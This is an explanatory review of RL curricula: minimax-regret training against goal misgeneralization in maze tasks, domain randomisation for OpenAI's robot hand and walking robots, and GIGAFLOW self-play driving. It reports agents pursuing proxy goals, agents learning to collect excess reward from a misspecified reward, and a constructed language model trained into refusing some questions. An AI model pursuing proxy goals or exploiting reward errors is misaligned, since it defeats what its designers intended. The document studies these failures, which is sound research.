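Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied what happens when levels that expose the wrong goal are present in training but rare. They compared a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is non-revealing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is revealing ("distinguishing" in the paper) by a margin C if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best true return. Revealing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and the rest are non-revealing.

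V(π, Λ) is the average true return of policy π over a distribution of levels Λ, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first theorem is about training that maximises average return, as domain randomisation does. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy perfectly and satisfies both

V(π, training) ≥ best V(training) − ε and

V(π, deployment) < best V(deployment) − βC.

The proof constructs this policy to act optimally for the proxy on every level and, on revealing levels, to choose a proxy-optimal behaviour that is bad for the true goal. By definition, it loses nothing on non-revealing levels. It loses at most 1 on revealing levels, which make up only a share α of training, so its average loss in training is at most α and therefore at most ε. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of levels. For example, if 1% of training levels are revealing, the policy loses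 at most 0.01 in average return during training. If every deployment level is revealing by a margin of 0.5, it loses more than 0.5 in deployment.

The theorem shows that this kind of training permits the wrong goal, but not that an agent will learn it. Which of the many nearly optimal policies the agent learns depends on the network and the learning algorithm.

The second theorem is about minimax regret. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, then for every deployment distribution

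V(π, deployment) ≥ best V(deployment) − ε.

The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. One policy could then be best on every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero, and a policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on each level. Deployment is a weighted mixture of levels, so the average regret there is also at most ε. This bound holds however rare the revealing levels are, because maximum regret does not depend on how often each level occurs. Conversely, only an approximate minimax-regret policy can be within ε of the best under every possible distribution.

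The two theorems differ less than they appear to, because ε measures a different thing in each. In the first it is the agent's average shortfall, and in the second it is the shortfall on the agent's worst level, which is much harder to make small. Average-return training also becomes safe if it is precise enough, since a policy within ε of the best average has an average regret of at most ε/α on the revealing levels. With ε at 0.01, that bound is 0.1 when a tenth of the levels are revealing (α = 0.1). When only a hundredth are, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. The practical question is whether a teacher that looks for high regret can get closer to its objective of a small worst-case regret than random sampling can get to the precision that makes average-return training safe.

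The second theorem extends to two less ideal cases. If the teacher finds levels whose regret is only within δ of the highest, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ. If the agent can't see the whole level, the guarantee also weakens by the amount by which unavoidable regret on the worst levels exceeds unavoidable regret in deployment. For example, if the teacher can build T-mazes, where guessing leaves a regret of 1, but deployment consists of fully visible mazes worth at most 0.9, the theorem guarantees nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the staged method of Beukman and colleagues could fix this.

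### Cheese, dishes and keys

The team tested the theory in three tasks based on those of Langosco and colleagues. Each uses a 13-by-13 maze in which every cell has a 25% chance of containing a wall, and the agent sees the whole maze.

| Task | Ordinary levels | Revealing levels | Wrong goal | Revealing share that random levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner | About 10% |
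| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same cell | Cheese and dish placed separately | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

*The three tasks and the results of domain randomisation, from Abdel Sadek and colleagues.*

In the last task, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. Picking up every key helps when keys are scarce, but wastes time when there are more keys than chests.

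The researchers varied the share of revealing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained agents at 0% and 100%. They trained each agent for 200 million steps, or 400 million for keys and chests, then tested it on 256 revealing levels. Agents trained by domain randomisation did badly on this test when the share of revealing levels was below that in the table. They were still competent, since they did well on ordinary levels, and in the revealing ones they reached the corner or the dish, or kept gathering keys they didn't need.

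Robust replay and ACCEL, which train on the levels where they estimate regret to be highest, mostly learned the right goal with smaller shares of revealing levels. In the corner task, every version did so when 1% of levels were revealing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret learned the right goal in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to one revealing level in 100,000. These methods needed fewer revealing levels because a mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is out of the corner, so those levels stayed in the buffer and made up a much larger share of training than of the generator's levels.

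Training for longer also gives an agent more practice on revealing levels, so the team tested whether it could replace regret-based methods. In the dish task, they ran domain randomisation for up to 1.5 billion steps. When 0.1% of levels were revealing, the agents gradually learned the right goal. At lower shares, the extra training helped little, and the agents still did worse than most of the regret-based methods had after 200 million steps. A regret-based run took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for domain randomisation, so its extra computing time doesn't explain the difference.

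The thresholds of 1% and 10% are specific to these tasks, just as the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun is specific to that game. In the dish task, for instance, the designers made the wrong goal easier to learn by showing the dish in six layers of the agent's input and the cheese in only one. When they showed the dish in one layer, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. Adding layers made domain randomisation much more likely to produce the wrong goal but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

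The team also tried teachers that selected levels for the lowest return instead of the highest regret. In the corner task, about 80% of the levels in these teachers' buffers were mazes in which the mouse could not reach the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels from the generator. Agents trained this way did badly even on ordinary mazes.

### Estimated and exact regret

Computing regret exactly required a program that could solve each level. For the two cheese tasks, the program found the shortest path to the cheese. For keys and chests, it compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting them. A designer who can write such a program hardly needs a learning agent, so exact regret mainly shows what a better estimate could achieve.

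The ordinary version was like MaxMC, but subtracted the agent's latest average return instead of the value function's predictions. There is good reason to distrust those predictions here. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, the value function gave its highest values near the wall at the end of the level, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. Its values also didn't match the agent's behaviour. When the team made the wall passable, agents that reached it always ran straight through, away from the place the value function rated highest.

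In keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation even when its regret estimate avoided the value function, and it failed to raise the share of revealing levels in training. The estimate relies on the agent's best return so far, which is a poor guide to what is possible in these levels. They have few chests, so the agent is unlikely to open many of them by chance. For example, if three chests are within reach but the agent usually opens one and has never opened more, its estimated regret is about 0 while its true regret is about 2. ACCEL also did worse than robust replay with the same estimate, perhaps because it made new levels by editing the wrong ones.

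This problem is most serious for an agent that has fully learned the wrong goal, because the estimate is zero on every revealing level where the agent never reaches the cheese. Other current scores have the same problem. *Frontier Learning* (2026), a method for training language models to reason, assigns zero regret to any problem the model never solves in a batch of attempts, because the model can't learn from it. Learnability, which *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses to choose levels, is also zero when the agent never succeeds. These scores can identify a revealing level only if the agent sometimes succeeds on it by accident.

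### What the simulator and the reward must supply

A teacher can only train an agent on levels that the teacher can produce. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits moved walls and the mouse but never took the cheese out of the corner, so when the generator produced no revealing levels, ACCEL couldn't find any. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, the agent learned the right goal even with a generator that always put the cheese in the corner. The designers didn't have to tell the program that the corner could mislead the agent, but they did have to let it move the cheese, which a designer who has never thought of the cheese being elsewhere may not do.

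Regret-based training sometimes produced agents that found the cheese anywhere in the maze, even when the revealing levels placed it only in a small region around the corner. Domain randomisation did badly for every size of region. However, when the team moved the cheese to each of 122 positions in one maze, agents trained by some of the methods failed at isolated positions.

If no training level is revealing, further training can even make an agent generalise worse. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a language model first trained to answer as one of two characters, chosen about equally often. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, with a reward for correct answers.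 Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The model could still have answered B questions, but training had selected Alice. She is the better policy on every A question, so no method of choosing among A questions could have prevented the failure. The researchers designed the model to fail in this way, so the result proves that such a failure is possible but does not show how common it is.

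The other requirement is a correct reward on the revealing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this as an assumption, and note that a designer's reward is most likely to be wrong in rare cases. In the corner task, if the program mistakenly rewards the mouse for reaching the corner wherever the cheese is, a mouse that goes there has no measured regret, and the teacher discards the levels that would have corrected it. If the program instead gives too much reward on some rare level, measured regret stays high until the agent learns to collect the excess reward, so the teacher trains it to do that. The 2023 CoinRun study considers a harder case, in which the agent can see revealing levels but never receives any reward on them. Regret can't help there, because no reward distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one.

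Even with a correct reward, regret doesn't separate an agent that is less useful than it could be from one that does damage. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose comparing an agent's performance with a baseline value, the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. An agent that falls below the baseline is harmful. They measure how harmful by comparing its shortfall with the gap between the baseline and the value of a world arranged without regard to what people want. Under this definition, a guarantee that the agent is within ε of the best return rules out harm only if the best return exceeds the baseline by at least ε. A mouse that misses its cheese does no damage, so the maze experiments can't show how well regret-based training would work where the wrong goal is destructive.

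### Which goal the agent learns

Theorems about what training permits don't predict which goal an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this with 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then trained with a different object. The researchers then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which one it reached first.

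A single score for each object was enough to predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs left out when fitting the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw with their yellow gem. Neither result therefore supports a general rule about which feature an agent will follow.

Agents also continued to favour features of the first object after training on the second, even when the second lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned to value the new object's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent that has learned to seek crosses and then trains on a cross of another colour can keep relying on shape, so it has little need to learn the colour. Reversing the two stages could therefore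 change an agent's final preferences considerably, which means the order of a curriculum can affect which goal an agent learns as well as how quickly it learns.

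## A robot hand trained on randomised physics

In the maze experiments, both the training and test levels were simulations. A robot controller trained in simulation has to work on a physical machine, which no setting of the simulator reproduces exactly. Real motors respond late, joints have play, and rubber fingertips grip in ways that a simulator only approximates. These differences cause the sim-to-real gap.

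Tests in simulation can hide this gap. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a policy that learned to ride without randomised physics or sensor noise. It survived about as often in simulation as a policy trained with them, but on the real bicycle it caused strong vibrations and an immediate fall.

In 2019 the AI company OpenAI used randomised physics for a harder task, manipulating a Rubik's cube with a humanoid robot hand. OpenAI trained the policy only in simulation, then used it to control the physical hand.

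### The hand and the cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), a conventional program called the Kociemba solver computed the moves needed to solve the puzzle, and the policy only had to carry them out. The policy had two kinds of goal: a flip, which brings a different face to the top, and a rotation, which turns the top face by 90 degrees. In training, it earned 5 points for each goal it reached and lost 20 for dropping the cube, with smaller rewards for progress towards a goal.

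Motion-capture equipment tracked the fingertips, and a separate neural network estimated the cube's position and orientation from three cameras. In most tests, sensors inside a modified cube measured how far each face had turned.

The vision network also trained on simulated images, and randomising their lighting, colours and camera positions greatly reduced its sim-to-real gap. Without randomisation, its average error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

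### Automatic domain randomisation

OpenAI had earlier trained a policy to turn a plain block in the same kind of hand, randomising the physics within ranges that people had spent months tuning. For the Rubik's cube, the team replaced this tuning with automatic domain randomisation (ADR), a curriculum that sets the ranges itself.

1. Each physical parameter, such as friction or the size of the cube, has a range with a lower and an upper end. Both ends start at the same calibrated value, so training begins on a single level.
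2. In a training episode, the program draws every parameter independently from its current range, and the policy practises on the resulting level.
3. In a test episode, the program sets one randomly chosen parameter to one end of its range and draws the others as usual. It records how many goals the policy reaches.
4. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves that end outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the end inwards. Otherwise, the end stays where it is.

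Suppose the upper limit on gravity is 11 m/s², and the thresholds are 10 and 20 goals. If the policy averages 23 goals with gravity at 11, the limit might rise to 11.2. If the policy later averages 7 goals at 11.2, the limit drops back to 11.

Unlike the regret-based teachers in the maze research, ADR doesn't need to estimate the best achievable return. It doesn't distinguish impossible settings from those that are merely too hard for the current policy, but in both cases the range stops growing. However, each test fixes only one parameter at the end of its range, so a good average can hide failures on the rare levels where several parameters are extreme at once.

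By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the width of the cube from 49 to 66 mm. The team didn't expect gravity to vary in the laboratory, but hypothesised that a policy able to handle such varied physics would have to learn to adjust to whatever physics it met, including physics the simulator couldn't represent exactly. The team also randomised delays and play in the motors, and used random neural networks to disturb the simulation in ways the ordinary parameters could not.

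Training the Rubik's cube policy took several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 CPU cores each, and produced about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

### Trials on the physical hand

To test each policy, the team gave the hand a solved cube and had it carry out a fixed scrambling sequence. This is as difficult as solving a scrambled cube but easier to set up. The full sequence required 26 rotations and 17 flips, for a total of 43 goals in a row. The team counted 22 goals as half the sequence and ran ten trials with each policy.

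| Training | Source of face angles | Mean goals reached | Half sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges, two weeks | Sensors in cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, months (XL) | Sensors in cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ADR, months (XXL) | Sensors in cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| ADR, months (XXL) | Cameras only | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

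*Physical trials with the Rubik's cube, from Akkaya and colleagues.*

The best policy completed the full sequence twice in ten trials. With so few trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. But the test was hard, since almost every scrambled cube can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter turns. Small failure rates also add up over a long sequence. If a hand had a 96% chance of reaching each goal, independently of the others, it would reach 43 in a row about 17% of the time.

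The two-week policies used equal computing power, but neither got halfway, so they are weak evidence about the value of ADR. A simpler task gives better evidence. The team had the hand turn a plain block to one random orientation after another, up to 50, again with ten trials per policy. After about 14 days of training, a policy with hand-tuned ranges averaged 2.7 successes in a row on the physical hand, and an ADR policy averaged 13.3. Their scores in simulation were almost the same, at 42.5 and 40.5. The best ADR policy, which trained for longer and at a larger scale, averaged 32.0 on the physical hand.

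Physical results like these depend heavily on the state of the equipment. OpenAI's earlier block-turning policy averaged 18.8 successes when it was new, but 4.0 when the team ran it again after changes to the hand and the simulation.

The comparison on the block task doesn't show whether ADR did better because it widened the ranges gradually or because it ended up with wider ones. By the team's measure, the ADR policy's ranges were typically at least 1.6 times as wide as the hand-tuned ones. To isolate the effect of the curriculum, the team took ADR's ranges from four points in training and trained new policies from scratch on each fixed set. It then compared these policies in simulation with a new ADR run.

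With ADR's curriculum, a policy reached a high score much sooner than any policy trained on fixed ranges, and policies with wider fixed ranges learned more slowly. The team did not test the fixed-range policies on the physical hand, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy trained on the full ranges from the start, for as long as it needed, would have transferred any worse.

The team also tested the hand with disturbances that were not in the simulation. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it and the cube with a blanket, and poked it with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy still managed several flips and rotations in each case. The team published videos but no success rates, so we know the policy could tolerate such disturbances, but we don't know how reliably it did so or how much its performance dropped.

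### Inferring the physics from memory

A policy without memory chooses its action from the current observation alone. If a slippery cube and a rough one look identical, it must use the same grip for both, which may be too loose for one and too tight for the other. A policy with a memory of the last few seconds can detect that the cube is slipping and tighten its grip.

OpenAI's policy had this kind of memory because its network included an LSTM, a component that carries an internal state from one step to the next. The network's weights stayed fixed after training, but its internal state changed as the hand turned the cube.

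Akkaya and colleagues tested the effect of this memory in 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 flips. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. This was partly because the cube started in a random position. But when the researchers erased the policy's internal state partway through a trial, the next flip was slower and later flips sped up again. They measured these times only in trials that reached all 50 flips, so that the improvement could not simply come from difficult levels dropping out.

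When they changed the physics instead of erasing the memory, the policy slowed down in the same way and also failed more often, probably because it kept acting as if the old physics applied. When they disabled a random joint, failures rose sharply and then gradually declined, though the policy never fully made up for the loss.

The researchers also tested whether the internal state contained information about the physics, by training a small separate network to predict from it whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The network's accuracy was close to chance at the start of a trial and rose above 80% within seconds. For the cube's mass, accuracy was only 50–60% with the Rubik's cube policy, perhaps because mass matters less for that task. In the block task, accuracy on size rose from 68% to 83% across four policies with progressively wider training ranges. The policies with wider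 ranges had also trained for longer, so the ranges may not be the only cause.

### A theorem about memory

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, give a theoretical reason for combining randomisation with memory. They assume that the simulator can produce M different environments, one of which matches the real world, and that nobody knows which one. They define the gap of a policy π as

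Gap(π) = V*(real) − V^π(real),

where V* is the best achievable return over H steps and V^π is the return that the policy gets. This is the policy's regret on the real level, which is slightly different from the drop in its score between simulation and reality.

The theorem is about a policy with memory that has the highest possible average return over the M environments. Its gap is at most of the order of

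D · √(M³ · H · log(MH)),

where D limits how long it takes, on average, to get from any state to any other by the fastest route. Apart from the slowly growing logarithm, the bound grows with the square root of H. If the task becomes 100 times longer, the bound on the total loss grows about tenfold, so the bound on the loss per step falls to about a tenth. Without memory, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to H, because the policy can keep making the same mistake at every step.

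The proof begins with a policy that experiments to find out which environment it is in and then acts accordingly. Suppose this policy loses at most C in any of the M environments. Domain randomisation finds a policy with at least as high an average return, so that policy's losses over all M environments add up to at most M · C. No loss can be negative, so its loss in the real environment is at most M · C. The rest of the proof shows that a good experimenting policy exists.

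Some of the conditions are hard to meet in practice. Training must find the best policy, and the real world must be among the simulated ones. The robot must also be able to get from any state to any other in a reasonable time. A hand that has dropped its cube can't pick it up again, so OpenAI's task meets this last condition only if someone puts the cube back. Chen and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, the gap can grow in proportion to H even for a policy with memory.

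When parameters vary continuously, there are infinitely many environments, and the theorem also requires that performance change smoothly around the real environment and that training include enough levels close to it. The main part of the bound is divided by the share of training levels that are close. Doubling the width of one range roughly halves this share, and doubling ten ranges divides it by about a thousand. The bound is an upper limit, so performance need not deteriorate this much, but it suggests that very wide ranges can be harmful even when they include the real world.

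### When ranges are too wide

Engineers find that training a policy on very different physics can make it too cautious. The policy may choose actions that are safe under all the conditions it trained on, and so move slowly or imprecisely even on a robot in normal condition. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the robot as accurately as is practical and randomising only what remains uncertain. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that randomising over very wide ranges can make a policy cautious without fixing the failures that occur on the real robot.

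The position of a range matters as well as its width. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) gives examples from walking robots. If the simulated friction is too high, the robot relies on grip that the real floor doesn't provide, and it slips. If the simulated payload is too heavy, the robot lifts its body too far and can tip over. If the payload is too light, the robot crouches too low and strains its joints.

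No choice of ranges can fix an error that the simulator has no parameter for. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, give the example of cogging torque, a magnetic pull inside a motor that changes with the motor's position. Their method adds disturbances to the joints in simulation, using a small neural network whose weights change at random every episode. They report that it made a 100-kilogram humanoid more robust than ordinary randomisation did.

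### The degree of robustness as a curriculum

*Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, November 2025) addresses overcaution by changing how robust the policy is trained to be. It builds on a form of training that prepares a policy for the worst physics within a distance ε of the normal simulator. When ε is zero, this is ordinary training. A large ε protects the policy against large errors in the simulator, but it can also make the policy overcautious or destabilise its training.

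Their method starts with a small ε and adjusts it after each round of training:

new ε = ε − η · (β + 2α(ε − ε_target)).

Here β measures how quickly the policy's worst-case return currently falls as ε, and with it the required robustness, increases. A second neural network estimates β. The constant α sets how strongly the method pulls ε towards its target, and η sets the size of each adjustment. For example, if α is 0.5, the target is 1 and ε is 0.2, the pull is 0.8. If β is 0.3, the pull is stronger and ε rises, but if β is 1, the worst-case return is falling too quickly and ε falls.

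The team tested the method on four simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. In one set of results, with a widely used learning algorithm called PPO, training with ε fixed at 1 scored better than ordinary training under the heaviest sensor noise (about 1,800 against 500) but worse without noise (about 3,000 against 3,500). When the team instead made large changes to mass, friction and damping, the curriculum scored about 2,000, compared with 1,000 for the fixed ε and almost nothing for ordinary training.

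Across all tests, the curriculum scored on average 11.8% higher than fixed ε and simpler schedules, and about 1.9 times as high as ordinary training. Some of its advantage over fixed ε may come from ending at a lower value, because the rule stops adjusting ε at ε_target − β/(2α), which is below the target whenever greater robustness still reduces performance. The team did not test the method on a physical robot.

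### Recent tests on walking robots

*HORIZON* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared widening parameter ranges gradually with widening them immediately for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Its curriculum saves a copy of the policy, then widens the range for one group of parameters, such as payload or motor strength. It accepts the new range only if the policy walks well in it and still performs nearly as well on the old range. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and tries another group or a smaller increase. ADR also narrows a range after failure, but it keeps the changes that the failed attempts made to the policy.

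In simulation, a policy that trained on the full ranges from the start mostly fell over early, so it learned little. A version of the curriculum that didn't restore saved copies also failed. Even with the complete method, more variety in training was not always better. When the researchers made all seven groups of parameters extreme at once, a policy trained on four of the groups succeeded in 36.8% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for a policy trained on all seven.

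Bai and colleagues also tested their policy on a real Go2 and compared it with one trained on fixed, narrow ranges. The fixed-range policy could not walk on legs extended by 15 centimetres, lost its balance when the front knees were locked, and barely stayed up with a 3-kilogram ball attached. They report that the curriculum policy generalised well to such changes, but don't give the number of trials. It is also unclear how much of the difference came from the order of training and how much from its wider ranges, because the fixed-range policy trained with the robot's mass varying by only 10%, while the curriculum could go up to five times the normal mass.

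In *TransCurriculum*, Mishra, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, with a curriculum that varied the speed command, terrain, friction and payload together. A second network predicted which combinations would bring high reward, and the program used those more often in training. They then tested the real robot in ten short runs on each surface. It succeeded in 90% of runs on carpet, at 4.1 metres per second. At lower speeds, it succeeded in 70% of runs on grass, 60% on pebbles and 50% on broken rocks.

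They also compared three versions of the curriculum by commanding the real robot to run at 5 metres per second. It reached 3.65 when the curriculum had varied only the speed command, 3.85 when it had also varied friction and payload, and 4.1 when it had varied terrain as well. In simulation the ranking was reversed, with top speeds of 6.3, 6.0 and 5.8. The study did not test a policy trained on the same broad conditions in a fixed mixture, so the real robot's gain could come from the wider range of conditions alone.

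How much a curriculum helps may also depend on the learning algorithm. OpenAI's hand and both of these walking robots were trained with PPO, which learns only from its latest attempts and so learns little from a batch of immediate falls. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that PPO struggled when the simulator pushed a humanoid every one to three seconds, while humanoids trained with two other algorithms learned to walk under the same pushes. Widening the randomisation gradually might matter less with those algorithms.

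### Robot hands since 2019

Researchers still use ADR to train robot hands. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses it to teach a simulated hand to turn a cube, and *DexFormer* (2026) combines it with a network with a memory of recent steps to grasp objects with real hands. *LUCID* (2026) uses a simpler relative of ADR, in which many ranges widen together as a single difficulty level increases. The level rises when attempts succeed and falls when they fail.

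Turning a cube in a physical hand remains difficult. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) reports ten trials with each of three policies on a four-fingered Allegro hand. The policy trained for that hand and the one trained on several kinds of hand both averaged 2.1 successful turns before dropping the cube. The third, which had never trained on the Allegro hand, averaged 0.8. OpenAI's average with a block was 32, but the hands, sensors and amounts of training differed too much to compare the methods directly.

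## Simulated drivers trained against copies of themselves

A driving simulator has to model other drivers, as well as the friction, mass and motor delays that a designer would model for a robot hand. Much of the difficulty of driving comes from what other drivers do. Replayed recordings of human traffic don't react to the agent, and scripted drivers react only in ways their programmers thought of.

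An agent can easily overfit to one kind of scenario. Abdelhamid, Vater and Ajanovic (2025), in *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making*, trained an agent on 1,000 highway scenarios in which the car ahead brakes. It reached its goal in 95.5% of new scenarios of that kind, but in only 57.5% of scenarios in which a car cut in from the next lane. An untrained agent acting at random reached its goal in 46%.

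In self-play, copies of the agent replace scripted traffic. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Apple applied this to driving on a very large scale, using a simulator called GIGAFLOW.

### One policy for every road user

Each GIGAFLOW world is a road map with 1 to 150 road users, who start in random places and head for random destinations. They may be cars, trucks, cyclists or pedestrians, but one network controls them all and learns from what happens to each. For every road user, the network receives a list of nearby road edges, traffic lights and other road users, with their positions, sizes and speeds.

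To stop the copies from all driving alike, the program varies the following:

- **Maps.** The program stretches, shears and mirrors eight road networks, with 136 km of road in all, to make 128 versions.
- **Vehicles.** Length ranges from 0.8 to 7 metres and width from 0.8 to 3 metres. Acceleration limits and the response to steering and throttle also vary.
- **Driving styles.** The reward combines nine terms, including reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, staying in lane and stopping at red lights. The program draws most of their weights at random for each driver, so some are cautious and a few will drive against the traffic. The policy knows the weights of the driver it is controlling, but not those of the others.
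- **Traffic lights.** The lights change at random intervals, and in a fifth of episodes there are none. A red light lasts at most 10 seconds, because a longer wait could make it worthwhile to run the light.
- **Mistakes.** Up to 5% of drivers sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The policy doesn't learn from these drivers' own experience, but the others have to cope with them.

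A full training run simulated 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors and took less than ten days. In that time the policy drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. At the team's estimate of under $5 per million km, the run cost less than $8,000.

### A curriculum that nobody designed

Automatic domain randomisation made the robot hand's task harder by widening the ranges of the simulation's physics parameters. In GIGAFLOW the ranges stay fixed, and the traffic changes because the policy driving it is learning. At first, copies of the policy crash almost at once, so there is little to learn beyond staying on the road. Queues, merges and crowded roundabouts can form only once the copies are able to keep moving.

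The team tracked this progress on a highway where an obstruction closed every lane but one. After 100 million steps of experience, the vehicles left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 5 billion, some could merge across several lanes, and after 100 billion, all did so reliably.

In chess, a better copy is a harder opponent, so self-play raises the difficulty automatically. It is less clear that this happens in driving. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most successes of self-play come from zero-sum games, whereas drivers can all arrive safely. A skilled driver may even be easier to share a road with than a poor one. GIGAFLOW's reckless and inattentive drivers probably help keep its traffic difficult.

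Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not compare the copies with any other kind of traffic, and later comparisons give mixed results on how much the copies help. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026), self-play training scored 33.2 on HUGSIM, a camera-based driving test, while training with a single learning car scored 30.1. But every vehicle in self-play supplies training data, so some of the gain may come from the extra experience. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage over training one car among recorded and rule-following traffic, although the self-play versions received twice as many updates. The evidence that self-play can produce a good driver is therefore much stronger than the evidence that its rising difficulty is the reason.

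### Discarding uninformative experience

Most driving is uneventful, even in a world with reckless drivers. A car that follows a clear, straight road gets about the reward it expected, and the policy learns almost nothing from it. GIGAFLOW therefore filters its experience before each update:

1. For every step, the program estimates the advantage, which is how much better or worse things turned out after the action than the value function had predicted.
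2. It finds the largest advantage in the batch, ignoring the sign, and averages it with those of earlier batches.
3. It discards every step whose advantage, again ignoring the sign, is below 1% of that average.

If the average is 5, for example, the program drops any step with an advantage between −0.05 and 0.05. The filter removed about 80% of steps and raised training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second. In shorter training runs, it also improved the final policy. Without it, performance levelled off much lower on one set of test routes, and in the team's own simulator up to 5% of episodes ended before the driver reached its destination.

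Positive value loss, one of the regret estimates in the maze research, is computed from the same advantages. It scores whole levels, while GIGAFLOW's filter selects individual steps and also keeps those that went worse than predicted. Errors in the value function should do less harm in GIGAFLOW, because the steps its filter drops have almost no estimated advantage and would barely have changed the policy anyway.

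### Tests on other groups' simulators

The team tested a single policy, with no further training, on three driving benchmarks built by other groups. CARLA's routes run one to three kilometres through synthetic towns, with staged hazards such as a pedestrian running into the road. nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes from recorded drives in real cities. In the versions the team used, simple rules control the surrounding cars.

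| Benchmark | Best earlier method | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, leaderboard test routes | 90 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 92 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 83 | 92 |
| nuPlan, Val14 scenes | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | at most 94.3 | 99.2 |

*Scores out of 100, from Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who reran the earlier CARLA method themselves.*

The earlier methods were specialised for their benchmarks. The CARLA method was a hand-designed program that also received exact positions, and the Waymax method had learned by imitating the human drivers in the recordings. Waymax has no overall score, so the team made one by multiplying the share of scenes without a crash or a departure from the road by progress. The team assumed full progress for the earlier methods, which favours them. GIGAFLOW's policy collided in 0.43% of the Waymax scenes, compared with 4.59% for the method trained by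 imitation.

The team classified few of the remaining failures as the policy's fault. Of 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, the benchmark's cars caused 55.6% in ways the policy could not avoid, such as by swerving into its vehicle. Another 41.7% were already under way when the scene began, and the remaining five were avoidable. None of the 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes was clearly avoidable. In CARLA, a third of the infractions were gridlocks caused by the simulator's traffic, and a fifth involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road.

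These tests can expose weaknesses that held-out levels from GIGAFLOW's own generator would miss. Those levels would have the same physics and scoring, and copies of the policy would still drive the other cars. A policy could do well on them by exploiting an error in the simulator or relying on a habit that all the copies share. In nuPlan and Waymax, the other drivers behave differently, and the maps and positions come from real sensor data, with missing traffic lights and obstacles that appear late. The benchmarks also use different scoring rules. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as a collision, while nuPlan does not penalise it.

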